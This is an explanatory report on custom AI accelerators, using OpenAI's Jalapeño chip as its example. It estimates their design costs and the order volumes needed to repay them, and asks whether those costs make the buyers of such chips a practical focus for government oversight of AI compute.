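# The design cost of custom AI chips as a basis for compute oversight

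## What is a custom AI chip, and why would its buyer be worth overseeing?

A custom AI chip is a processor that a company orders for its own artificial intelligence work, to run in its data centres or those of its partners. It is a type of AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American designer that sells to a wide range of customers, accounts for most of the world's AI computing capacity, but several large technology companies now also order their own accelerators. A custom chip costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars before a factory has made one usable unit, so it makes sense only for a company that will use a great many of them. Governments might therefore be able to oversee AI computing power, or "compute", by watching the few companies able to place such orders. Whether this would work depends partly on how the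 work of producing a chip is divided.

### One chip, from architecture to data centre

Jalapeño, the first accelerator from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because it is recent and fairly well documented. It is built for inference (running finished models for users), not training. OpenAI is the commissioning firm, meaning that it orders the chip and pays for its design. Design work began in mid-2024, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's engineers decided the architecture, which is how the chip divides its area and power among arithmetic, memory and communication. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the main reasoning was that memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text, so the chip should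 move data as little as possible.

Before a factory can make a chip, designers turn its architecture into a detailed model of the circuit's logic and then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate that model into a physical layout, as the think tank IAPS explains in *How AI Chips Are Made*. They license some standard parts as ready-made "IP cores", such as the block that connects a chip to a network. Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together account for more than 60% of the market for EDA software and 70% of the market for IP cores, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The designers also simulate the circuit, scan its code for errors and write formal proofs about parts of the logic, because the transistors can't be changed once the chip is made.

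Designers do all this work for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as 7nm or 3nm once referred to the size of features on the chip but are now only labels. The factory supplies a kit of rules and data for its node, and the designers fit the layout to it. OpenAI's design partner for Jalapeño was Broadcom, an American chip company. A design partner turns a customer's architecture into a manufacturable chip. *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip* (OpenAI, 2026) credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation" and the networking. *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom brought knowledge of connectivity and other areas.

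The design stage ends at tape-out, when the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. Jalapeño reached tape-out in late 2025, according to the timeline OpenAI showed at an industry conference, which ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes. OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues get about 16 months because they count from when OpenAI began hiring the team, whereas ServeTheHome counts from the first logic code. The longer figure is probably the better guide to how long a newcomer would need, even one with plenty of money and an experienced partner.

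The factory belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, meaning a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* gives the manufacturing process as TSMC's 3nm node. Making the chip requires a mask set, which is a set of patterned plates, unique to the design, that work like stencils. Machines coat a 300 mm disc of silicon (the wafer) with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a mask, etch away the material that the pattern leaves uncovered, and start again with the next layer. The process takes hundreds of steps. A finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies, some of which will not work. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, calls Jalapeño's die "reticle-sized", meaning about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A die that big is more likely than a smaller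 one to contain a defect.

The good dies then need memory. Most large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Joining the processor and memory in one package is a separate specialized step called advanced packaging, and TSMC's process for it is called CoWoS. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* reports that TSMC handles both the wafers and the packaging for OpenAI. Each finished Jalapeño has 216 GiB of memory and is rated at 700 watts.

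Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, supplies the boards and racks. Up to 2,048 chips can be networked into one system, in which the accelerators alone draw about 1.4 megawatts at their rated power. The racks go to the data centres of Microsoft and other partners. In August 2026 OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year and expected large volumes in 2027.

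A chip like this involves several parties that are easy to confuse. OpenAI ordered it, Broadcom helped design it, TSMC makes it, Microsoft holds the hardware as host, and ChatGPT users will use it without knowing which processor is involved. Some of these roles can pass to other firms while the commissioning firm stays the same. OpenAI's general manager in Korea, for example, said in September 2026 that the company was working with Samsung on producing its next-generation chips.

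### Custom chips, merchant chips and two kinds of cost

Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are merchant chips, accelerators designed for sale to many customers. The OECD similarly distinguishes "fabless" companies, which design chips to sell and have others manufacture them, from "systems companies", which design chips for their own products and services. TechInsights calls the Jalapeño chip "captive silicon".

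People in the industry often call custom accelerators ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which conflates how narrow a chip's task is with who may buy it. The OECD describes ASICs as typically hard-wired to suit a specific AI algorithm, but that description fits OpenAI's Jalapeño chip poorly. Shan and colleagues watched it run several models, including ones from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's engineers had it play the video game *Doom* as a joke. Other companies could presumably use such a chip, so only OpenAI's decision not to sell it keeps it custom. In August 2026, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios that he could not imagine when the company would have any to spare (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). A month later, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* that the company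 had not ruled out a broader rollout. If OpenAI did start selling the chips, they would reach firms that had never commissioned a chip themselves.

The economics turn on a distinction between two kinds of cost. Non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) is the one-time cost of designing and verifying a chip and preparing it for manufacture, mask set included. The commissioning firm owes it whether it then orders a thousand units or a million. Recurring cost is what each further unit takes to make, package and test. If NRE is *F*, recurring cost per chip is *c* and the firm orders *N* chips, then

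average cost per chip = *F*/*N* + *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $300 million. The design then adds $30,000 to the cost of each chip if the firm makes 10,000 of them, but only $300 if it makes a million. The first figure is nearly the $34,000 that Epoch AI gives as the release price of Nvidia's H100, the flagship of 2022. The firm also has to pay for each new design. OpenAI was already well into developing its second-generation chip before the first entered service, and the OECD notes that new accelerators typically appear every one or two years, so a firm has limited time to spread the cost of each design.

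### Why governance researchers look at compute

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of an AI system, along with data and algorithms. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) that hardware is the natural focus for government controls because software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for overseeing compute, based on four of its properties.

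Governments can detect compute, at least in large quantities. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Installations that size need large buildings, power connections and permits, though they concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. A government that finds the building still does not know which models run there, or even whether the work is AI, since most data centres host other computing too.

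People who want to use an AI chip must own it or rent time on it, and an owner can cut a renter off. While one person is using a chip, others can't use it. Neither limit applies to published data and algorithms, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can easily share it.

Chips can be counted, and they have measurable specifications such as operations per second and memory bandwidth. These specifications are a little harder for outsiders to learn when the chips are captive, because a company that builds chips for its own use doesn't have to tell customers what they can do, as a merchant seller does. OpenAI and Broadcom disclosed few details when they unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, and OpenAI chose to release the full specifications in August.

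Finally, only a few companies can supply the most advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues pointed to TSMC, which fabricates the chips; the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on; Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for data centre GPUs; and a few large cloud providers. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview, nearly all leading-edge AI chips still come from TSMC and all the lithography machines from ASML, while Nvidia accounted for just over 66% of AI computing capacity in late 2025. The two Nvidia figures are not comparable, but the later one is more useful for studying custom chips because it counts Google's and Amazon's own accelerators as well as GPUs.

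Researchers call a stage of supply with so few actors a chokepoint, because monitoring or restricting those actors affects everyone downstream. Most proposals would monitor chips at the factory or when they change hands. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report each movement of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a registry tractable because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14nm as of 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) repeats three of the four properties (detection, counting and concentrated supply), adds that advanced training takes many chips, and proposes monitoring where chips are and how their owners use them. None of these arguments or proposals depends on what a chip costs to design.

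### The argument in five premises

The link between design cost and a small number of buyers comes from the economics literature. The OECD, writing about competition rather than oversight, says that very high upfront costs make ASICs hard to commercialise and that only the largest technology firms active in AI have deployed them. Combining this with the governance literature gives an argument for overseeing the buyers of custom chips, though neither literature appears to make the whole argument. It has five premises, each of which could be false.

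1. **The cost of designing an accelerator is high and fixed.** This would be false if a firm could get a serviceable chip cheaply, perhaps by using an older process node, by licensing most of the design or by handing much of the engineering to AI. OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design, though a shorter schedule is not the same thing as a smaller bill. The cost would also stop being fixed, from the buyer's side, if a design partner absorbed it and charged more per chip.

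2. **A firm recovers that cost only over large volumes.** A custom chip that saved a great deal per unit could pay for itself over a small order. Some buyers, a government for example, may not need to recover the money at all. Others may get something from the project besides cheaper computing: TechInsights thinks Jalapeño gives OpenAI negotiating leverage with Nvidia.

3. **So few firms can commission custom chips.** This fails if many firms turn out to be large enough, or if smaller ones can pool their orders or persuade investors to carry the cost. The word "so" needs testing too. Buyers might be few for some other reason, say because only a handful of companies can fund gigawatt data centres. A government might then still do well to watch them, but the price of designing a chip would have nothing to do with it.

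4. **Those firms are identifiable and within reach of law.** A firm that ordered through an intermediary, so that the foundry never learned who would run the chips, would not be identifiable. A firm in a country whose government declined to cooperate might be perfectly well known and still out of reach.

5. **Watching them reveals an important share of AI computing power.** The sensible unit is capacity, not chips, because chips differ so much: Nvidia accounted for about half of the units sold by late 2025 but a good deal more of the capacity. The premise would be false if custom chips supplied only a sliver of the total, or if knowing who ordered them told a regulator little about who was running what. A good deal also hangs on what "watching" covers. OpenAI said in August that it would go on deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other partners widely, for both training and inference. A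 regulator who saw only OpenAI's custom orders would miss all of those. One who audited the company's whole fleet would find them, but would then be overseeing OpenAI as a large user of compute, and could have picked it out without knowing that it had ever ordered a chip of its own.

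## What does it cost to design an AI accelerator?

Published estimates of the one-time cost of designing an accelerator range from about $3 million to $1 billion. Part of the spread arises because the cheapest chips use old process nodes, but the estimates also cover very different things. Some are for a single chip with many licensed parts, while others are for a chip designed from scratch or a whole platform, including the software to run it. Judging how many firms could commission a custom chip today requires a figure for a large accelerator at 3nm or 2nm, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño. No company appears to have published the full cost of designing one, so the best substitute is to estimate each part of the cost and compare the total with figures from industry sources.

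### What the money buys

The most detailed public breakdown is *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which models the non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs of data centre chips for four jobs (mining Bitcoin, mining Litecoin, converting video and running neural networks) at nodes from 250nm to 16nm. Its inputs are the researchers' own design work, vendors' quotes, published salaries and industry interviews, at late-2016 prices. Those prices are out of date, but the model still helps show which costs rise with newer nodes and why.

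**Architecture and front-end design.** Front-end engineers write and test the code that describes the chip's logic. Khazraee and colleagues found that the cost of this work hardly changes with the process node and depends mostly on how complicated the design is. Their neural-network chip consists of copies of one block, so it needed only 30 engineer-months, at about $190,000 a year per engineer including overheads. Modern teams are much larger. OpenAI had 40 people on its first chip in February 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, which amounts to 480 engineer-months over a year. Newer nodes still raise front-end costs indirectly, because they fit more transistors on a die and architects tend to use them.

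In **physical design**, back-end engineers turn the logic into a layout. The Moonwalk model prices their labour per gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. The rate is about 13 cents at every node from 250nm to 28nm, then doubles to 26 cents at 16nm. It rises partly because the lines at 16nm are too close together to print in one exposure, so the foundry splits some layers between two masks, a technique called double patterning, and the layout has to obey stricter rules. The newer transistors also pack heat more densely, which gives engineers more to check. Engineers can lay out one block and copy it, so the model charges only for the 1.5 million gates in a single block of the neural-network chip, plus a small allowance for connecting the copies.

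In 2016, a licence for physical design software cost $20,000 a month, while the engineer using it cost about $13,000 a month, including overheads. When a new process node doubles the hours of physical design, software costs therefore rise by more than labour costs.

The price of a licensed circuit block rises steeply with newer nodes only if the block is partly analogue. A controller for PCI Express, a standard link between a processor and the rest of a server, cost $125,000 at every node from 65nm to 16nm. The matching physical interface, the circuit that sends signals off the chip, rose from $325,000 to $775,000 over the same nodes. Design software can map the controller onto a new node because it is ordinary logic, but engineers have to rework much of the interface by hand.

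**Verification.** The number of possible interactions between a chip's blocks grows faster than the number of blocks, so large chips with many different parts are especially expensive to check for errors. Khazraee and colleagues include this work in their labour figures. SemiAnalysis' mid-2022 *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* calls verification and validation (testing the design before and after manufacture) the largest single cost of a new chip.

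**Masks.** A leading-edge chip has more than 60 patterned layers, each with its own mask, and finer patterns make each mask more expensive. Khazraee and colleagues put the cost of a full set at $65,000 for 250nm and $5.7 million for 16nm, nearly 90 times as much. SemiAnalysis's later figures show further increases.

| Process node | Mask set, Khazraee and colleagues (2017) | Mask set, SemiAnalysis (2022) |
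|---|---|---|
| 250nm | $65,000 | |
| 90nm | $560,000 | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 40nm | $1.25 million | |
| 28nm | $2.25 million | over $1 million |
| 16nm | $5.7 million | |
| 7nm | | over $10 million |
| 3nm | | around $40 million |

**Package design.** The Moonwalk model includes $105,000 for designing a conventional package, in which the die sits face down on a small circuit board. An accelerator with high-bandwidth memory usually also needs a silicon interposer, a piece of silicon with wiring that connects the processor to the memory. Public estimates rarely price that design work separately, but it seems to be raising contract prices. In 2026 Digital Today reported that South Korean design houses were getting higher contract prices, and linked this to advanced packaging and to the bundling of licensed blocks and design tools into their services.

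The design cost includes system software, the code that lets a data centre use the chip. In the Moonwalk model, writing this code for a neural-network chip takes only nine engineer-months, or roughly $140,000 of labour, because the chip runs one kind of program for an existing service. A general accelerator needs compilers, libraries of mathematical routines and debugging tools, and its owner has to keep them working as AI models change.

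### What the Moonwalk model gives for a deep-learning chip

Khazraee and colleagues calculated a cost of $3.3 million for the neural-network chip at 40nm, $4.3 million at 28nm and $8.6 million at 16nm. Multiplying out their rates gives the approximate breakdown below, which sums to within about 2% of the published totals.

| Component ($ million) | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask set | 1.25 | 2.25 | 5.70 |
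| Front-end labour and software | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Physical design labour and software | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Licensed blocks | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| Circuit board, firmware and cloud software | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Package | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Published total** | **3.26** | **4.30** | **8.62** |

Masks account for most of the increase. Their share of the total rises from 38% at 40nm to 66% at 16nm, while all other costs combined rise only from $2.0 million to $2.9 million. The cost also depends on the type of chip. At 16nm, the model gives $6.5 million for a Bitcoin miner, which needs almost no licensed blocks, and $10.1 million for a video converter, which has to access external memory.

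These figures are low, and they are for a simple chip. It keeps its data in memory on the die, so the model includes no high-bandwidth memory or interposer. The figures are also for a small team that gets the design right the first time, so they exclude the cost of a second tape-out, which real projects often need.

### When the first tape-out fails

A chip can fail because of a design error even if the foundry manufactures it correctly. The firm that commissioned the chip then has to find the error, correct the layout, pay for new masks and wait for new wafers. Reuters reported in February 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip, and that a failed tape-out would have to be repeated.

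Intel's server processors show how long repeated revisions can delay a chip. Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions by SemiAnalysis's count. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had been through 12 versions by mid-2022 and still wasn't ready to ship in volume. SemiAnalysis blamed weak verification, and noted that Nvidia often gets from first silicon to product in under a year. Intel sells enough processors to absorb the cost of the extra masks. For a start-up or a company new to chips, the same delays could end the project, as SemiAnalysis thinks happened to chips at Meta and Microsoft.

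The cost of a revision is unclear. SemiAnalysis says each one requires at least some new masks, generally for the critical layers, and that these are very expensive. A reader commented on the article that a correction leaves about 99% of a revised mask unchanged, so most of the checking that made the first set expensive doesn't have to be repeated. Both could be right, depending on the error. At $40 million for about 60 masks, the average 3nm mask costs about $670,000, so a fix that changed 15 of them would cost around $10 million, or somewhat more if those masks were for the finest layers. An error in the arrangement of the transistors could require replacing nearly the whole set.

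The delay may cost more than the masks. A team of 200 engineers, at an assumed $450,000 each per year including overheads, costs $45 million for every six months of delay. The firm also keeps buying or renting other companies' accelerators in the meantime. These costs are all still fixed, as the argument for oversight requires, but the firm cannot know them in advance.

Some companies choose to pay for more than one tape-out. Tesla's AI5 chip taped out at Samsung several months after it did at TSMC, according to Shilov (2026), *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. Foundries have different layout rules, so Tesla would have needed two physical designs and two sets of masks. In return, it gets a second source of supply.

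### From $35 million to $725 million

In *Chiplet Cloud*, Peng, Davidson and colleagues (2023) extended the Moonwalk model to a 7nm chip for running large language models. They estimated an NRE of about $35 million, covering masks, design tools, licensed blocks, a conventional package, server design and labour. They proposed a relatively small chip with all its memory on the die, partly to avoid the cost of advanced packaging. Because they considered the NRE hard to estimate, they varied it by 30% in either direction and also examined a case where it was $100 million.

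SemiAnalysis gave a somewhat higher range for the same node, reporting that several start-ups it had worked with produced chips on TSMC's 7nm process for $50 million to $75 million, including all software, design and tape-out costs. This is the more persuasive of the two 7nm figures because it comes from finished chips. However, it is second-hand, the start-ups are unnamed, and it would exclude any that ran out of money before tape-out.

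The best-known high estimate comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which around 2023 put the cost of developing a fairly large 2nm chip at $725 million (Shilov, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). Software accounts for $314 million of that and verification for $154 million, leaving $257 million for everything else. Shilov notes that the estimate is for a company with no existing designs that develops everything itself, using traditional methods rather than AI-assisted design tools. IBS acknowledges that many companies, particularly start-ups, find cheaper routes (Morphy, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*).

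In February 2025, Reuters published a figure in between, reporting that a new design for "an ambitious, large-scale program" could cost $500 million for one version of a chip, and that the necessary software and peripherals could double this. It attributed the number to industry sources who know chip design budgets. The same figure appears in *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026), from April 2026, and in Reuters' *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*, from that August. The wording of the two 2026 articles is almost identical, so the three reports probably amount to one estimate. That estimate is for a large program, not for OpenAI's own first chip. The 2025 article said that OpenAI, with a team of 40, would have to hire hundreds of engineers to match the much larger efforts at Google and Amazon.

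| Estimate | Date | Node | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khazraee and colleagues | 2017 | 16nm | $8.6 million | One simple chip with licensed blocks |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | 7nm | $35 million | One chip without high-bandwidth memory, plus its server |
| SemiAnalysis | 2022 | 7nm | $50–75 million | A start-up's chip and all its software |
| Reuters | 2025 | leading edge | $500 million | One version of a chip in a large programme |
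| IBS, via Shilov | about 2023 | 2nm | $725 million | A large chip built from nothing, with software |
| Reuters | 2025 | leading edge | up to $1 billion | The $500 million chip with software and peripherals |

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The $725 million figure is about 20 times the $35 million one. Newer masks account for little of the difference. A 3nm set costs about $30 million more than a 7nm set, and although a 2nm set presumably costs more still, masks could not plausibly add hundreds of millions. Software accounts for much more, since the IBS estimate falls to $411 million without it. That is fairly close to the $500 million that Reuters gives for a chip alone.

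That still leaves a gap of nearly 12 times. Estimates can differ by ten times or more even for the same node, which helps to explain it. When 16nm and 14nm were new, IBS projected that a system-on-chip, which combines many different functions, would cost up to $300 million at those nodes. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, from the mid-2010s, found that companies were generally spending $20 million to $50 million, provided they had plenty of existing blocks to reuse. The Moonwalk figure for 16nm is $8.6 million. At 40nm, the Moonwalk figure is $3.3 million, while a Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip designed from scratch would cost $40 million to $50 million.

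Differences in design cost come largely from how much of the chip is new. A company that licenses its memory interface, network links and processor cores has to design only the parts that make its chip different, though it must still check that everything works together. A company that designs all of these itself needs specialists for each. A greater variety of parts also raises the cost. A phone processor might contain a camera processor, a radio and a graphics unit, while most of an AI accelerator is one arithmetic block repeated many times. Estimates based on systems-on-chip, such as phone processors, are therefore likely to overstate the cost of an accelerator with the same number of transistors.

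Published estimates differ less in their unit prices than their totals suggest. Khazraee and colleagues took their rate for back-end labour from a 2014 white paper by IBS, the consultancy that publishes the highest totals. They differ from IBS mainly in how many hours of work they think a chip needs and how much software they think comes with it.

High estimates of design cost are a poor guide to what a frugal start-up pays, but large companies do spend sums of this order. SemiAnalysis dismissed one chart of high costs, which it attributed to IDC and McKinsey, as incorrect, but that seems too strong a verdict on high estimates in general. Shilov notes that Nvidia and its peers put hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions, into a platform (a common architecture and the several chips they build from it). How much of that budget is assigned to each chip depends partly on accounting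 choices. The same is true of a custom programme like Google's, where each generation reuses circuits and software from the one before.

Some of the low estimates also come from people with a commercial interest. Cadence and Synopsys sell tools and licensed blocks meant to keep design costs down, and chip designers are less likely to buy them if they think a new design is unaffordable.

### What design partners' accounts show

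Companies that commission chips rarely publish the budget for an individual chip, but their design partners sometimes report how much customers pay them for non-recurring engineering (NRE).

Alchip, a Taiwanese design partner that specialises in AI accelerators, had sales of $223 million in the third quarter of 2025, with 30% to 40% of it from NRE, according to SemiWiki. All its customers together therefore paid $67 million to $89 million for design work that quarter. Most of the quarter's revenue came from designs at 7nm and 5nm, and only 19% from 3nm and 2nm. Alchip's gross margin rose from 21% to 28% as the share of NRE grew, so design payments evidently include a healthy profit for Alchip.

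Global Unichip (GUC), another Taiwanese design company, publishes monthly figures. It reported NRE revenue of NT$1,179 million (roughly $37 million) for December 2025, a quarter of its sales (GUC, 2026). In January, NRE and licensed blocks together brought in NT$564 million (about $18 million), according to its next report. Customers pay in instalments as a design reaches milestones, so a single month's revenue reveals little. Still, one 3nm mask set at SemiAnalysis's price would have used up all of GUC's NRE revenue for December.

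Accounts like these make it unlikely that a typical customer pays its design partner close to $500 million for one chip. If a customer paid Alchip $300 million over 18 months, that would average $50 million a quarter, more than half of what Alchip received from all its customers in that quarter. Charges in the tens of millions of dollars per design fit the accounts better, perhaps passing $100 million for the largest chips. But the accounts leave out what customers spend on their own architects, verification engineers and programmers, which could easily be the larger part of the design cost for a company like Google or OpenAI. Alchip is also a modest firm, with revenue of $992 million in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026), and the biggest programmes may go to bigger partners such as Broadcom.

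Alchip's financial results may soon provide better evidence of design costs. Alchip (2026) told investors to expect strong NRE revenue from a 2nm accelerator due to tape out by the end of the year. If that project dominates the company's design income for a quarter or two, outsiders will be able to estimate roughly what the customer paid.

### A low, middle and high figure for 2026

For a large accelerator at 3nm or 2nm, **$100 million** is a reasonable low estimate. Replacing the $10 million mask set in SemiAnalysis's range for 7nm start-ups with a $40 million one gives $80 million to $105 million. To stay near that figure, a firm would have to license most of its blocks, keep its team small and avoid an expensive repeat of the tape-out. The estimate includes the start-up's software but leaves out the rise in engineers' pay and the price of licensed blocks since 2022, so few projects are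 likely to cost less.

The middle figure is **$300 million**. Suppose 200 engineers, counting the design partner's staff, work for two years at $450,000 a year each, which comes to $180 million. The masks add $40 million, a partial second tape-out $20 million, and licensed blocks, design software, package design and prototypes perhaps another $60 million. The headcount, the pay and the $60 million are assumptions. Two hundred people is well above the 40 OpenAI had in early 2025 and below the many hundreds a programme on Google's scale would employ.

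The high figure is **$500 million**, which comes from Reuters' industry sources and is roughly supported by the IBS estimate with software excluded. It would apply to a company that designs much of the chip itself and aims for the best performance available. OpenAI started small but could end up in this class, since it wants its custom chips to power 10 gigawatts of computing by 2029, according to Axios. The middle and high figures exclude software. Software might add little for a firm whose earlier chips already run the same programs, but it might double the cost for a newcomer, bringing the high figure to $1 billion.

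All three estimates are rough. The middle one could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, mostly because labour is the largest item and the least documented. AI-assisted design adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI says it halved the usual development time for Jalapeño (Roach, 2026, *‘This is how AI should be used’*). If it also halved the engineering hours, the middle estimate would fall from $300 million to $210 million, and masks, licences and the repeat tape-out would make up more than half of the total.

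## How many chips must a buyer use before a custom design pays?

A firm recovers the cost of designing a chip only if the chip does the firm's computing for less than the merchant chips it would otherwise buy. Designing a large accelerator costs roughly $100 million to $500 million, so the firm may need to use anywhere from several thousand to several hundred thousand chips to break even. The number depends as much on the saving per chip as on the design cost.

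### The break-even volume

A custom chip costs *F*/*N* + *c* on average, where *F* is the NRE, *N* the number ordered and *c* the recurring cost. Suppose that a merchant chip costs *P* and that the custom chip does a fraction *r* of its work. One custom chip then replaces *r* merchant chips, which makes it worth *rP* to the firm. The firm breaks even when the average cost equals that value:

*F*/*N* + *c* = *rP*

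Solving for *N* gives the break-even volume:

*N* = *F* / (*rP* − *c*)

The denominator is the saving on each chip. If it is zero or negative, no order is large enough to recover the design cost.

Suppose *P* = $30,000 and *c* = $12,000, which are round numbers and don't describe any particular custom chip. The value of *P* is the bottom of the $30,000 to $40,000 price range that Cuofano (2025), in *This Week In Business AI*, gives for Nvidia's B200, which costs about $6,400 to produce. The value of *c* is higher than that production cost because a firm that orders through a design partner also pays the partner's margin. Epoch AI, for example, estimates what Google pays for its TPUs (the company's custom accelerators) by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the production cost. A partner that sold a $6,400 chip for $12,000 would earn a gross margin of 47%.

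| NRE | Break-even volume if *r* = 0.5 | Break-even volume if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 25,000 | 6,250 |
| $100 million | 33,000 | 8,300 |
| $300 million | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| $500 million | 167,000 | 42,000 |
| $1 billion | 333,000 | 83,000 |

The lowest NRE is the maximum SemiAnalysis reported for a start-up's 7nm chip, and the highest is Reuters' figure for a large programme, including software.

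A chip with *r* = 0.8 does 60% more work than one with *r* = 0.5, but it saves four times as much per chip ($12,000 against $3,000), so it needs a quarter of the volume to break even. When savings are close to zero, small changes have large effects on the break-even volume. If Nvidia cut its price by 10%, to $27,000, the weaker chip would save only $1,500 and its break-even volume would double. At $24,000 it would save nothing. The better chip would still save money at that price, but a $500 million design would need 69,000 units to break even instead of 42,000.

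Until recently, almost no buyer could use this many chips. Systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in 2024. At the illustrative prices, replacing a 10,000-chip system with custom chips half as capable would take 20,000 chips, too few to repay even a $75 million design. Replacing Colossus would take 400,000, more than twice the number needed to repay a $500 million design.

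The formula omits electricity, cooling and buildings. A chip rated at 700 watts, like OpenAI's Jalapeño, uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours if it runs at full power for three years. That electricity costs around $2,000 at 2021 US commercial rates, which is small compared with a $30,000 purchase price. Peng and colleagues calculated that the purchase makes up 97.7% of the total cost of owning an Nvidia A100 GPU bought at retail and run at half its capacity.

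Even so, running costs can determine whether a custom design pays when the saving per chip is small, because a firm needs more custom chips than merchant chips to do the same work. Suppose powering, cooling and housing either kind of chip costs $5,000 over its life. The full cost is then $35,000 for a merchant chip and $17,000 for a custom one. At *r* = 0.5, the saving per custom chip falls from $3,000 to $500, so a $500 million design needs a million chips to break even. At *r* = 0.8, the break-even volume rises only from 42,000 to 45,000. A custom chip that is half as fast as a merchant chip therefore also has to use much less power, or the firm will spend most of its savings on hosting.

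### Failure, delay and short product lives

The table assumes that the chip works. If a design has a probability *p* of success, and a failure costs the whole NRE, then the expected saving covers the cost only when

*N* = *F* / (*p*(*rP* − *c*))

A 50% chance of success doubles every volume in the table. The doubled figure is somewhat too high for a firm that cancels early, since it avoids paying for masks, but too low for one that could not afford to lose the money. Experienced teams need fewer chips because they are more likely to succeed. With a $300 million design and *r* = 0.8, a newcomer with a 50% chance of success needs 50,000 chips, while a team with a 90% chance needs about 28,000.

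Delay reduces *r*, because merchant chips keep improving. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100, from 2016. That is an average gain of about 60% a year, although the gains came in steps with each new generation. Suppose a firm plans a chip that will do 0.8 of the work of a $30,000 merchant chip, but it arrives a year late. If $30,000 now buys 60% more computation, *r* falls to 0.5 even though the chip works as designed, and the break-even volume for a $500 million design quadruples from 42,000 to 167,000 chips. By this measure, a year's delay could be worse than even odds of failure.

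How long a firm keeps ordering a design also matters. To reach 42,000 chips over two years, it needs to order 21,000 a year. If the chip is six months late and its successor arrives on schedule, the firm has only 18 months and needs to order at a rate of 28,000 a year. If the firm replaces the design after one year, it needs to order all 42,000 in that year, unless the new chip reuses enough of the old one to count as part of the same investment.

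### The same threshold as a yearly bill

A firm considering its first chip may not know *r* or *c*, but it does know what it spends on computing. Let *B* be the yearly bill for the work that the custom chip would take over, *s* the fraction of the bill it would save and *T* the number of years it would be in use. Total savings are *sBT*, so the firm breaks even when

*B* = *F* / (*sT*)

If a custom chip cuts a buyer's chip bill by 30% for three years, a $500 million design breaks even when that bill would otherwise be about $560 million a year. The break-even bill is $333 million a year for the middle estimate of $300 million, and $83 million a year for a $75 million design.

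The two formulas agree. Considering only purchase prices, *s* equals 1 − *c*/(*rP*), which is 20% when *r* = 0.5 and 50% when *r* = 0.8. At 20%, a $500 million design breaks even if the buyer would otherwise spend $833 million a year on merchant chips, or $2.5 billion over three years. That would buy 83,000 merchant chips at $30,000 each, equivalent to 167,000 custom chips.

Only work that the chip can do counts towards *B*. OpenAI's chip is for inference, so money the company spends on training doesn't help repay its design cost. Work that would be too expensive to adapt to the chip's software doesn't count either.

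The formula also counts a dollar saved in three years as equal to a dollar spent now. Suppose the firm's capital costs 10% a year, it pays the NRE on average a year before deployment, and the savings arrive evenly over the next three years. The bill needed to justify a $500 million design then rises from $560 million to about $700 million. If the design also has a 50% chance of failing, the bill needed doubles to $1.4 billion.

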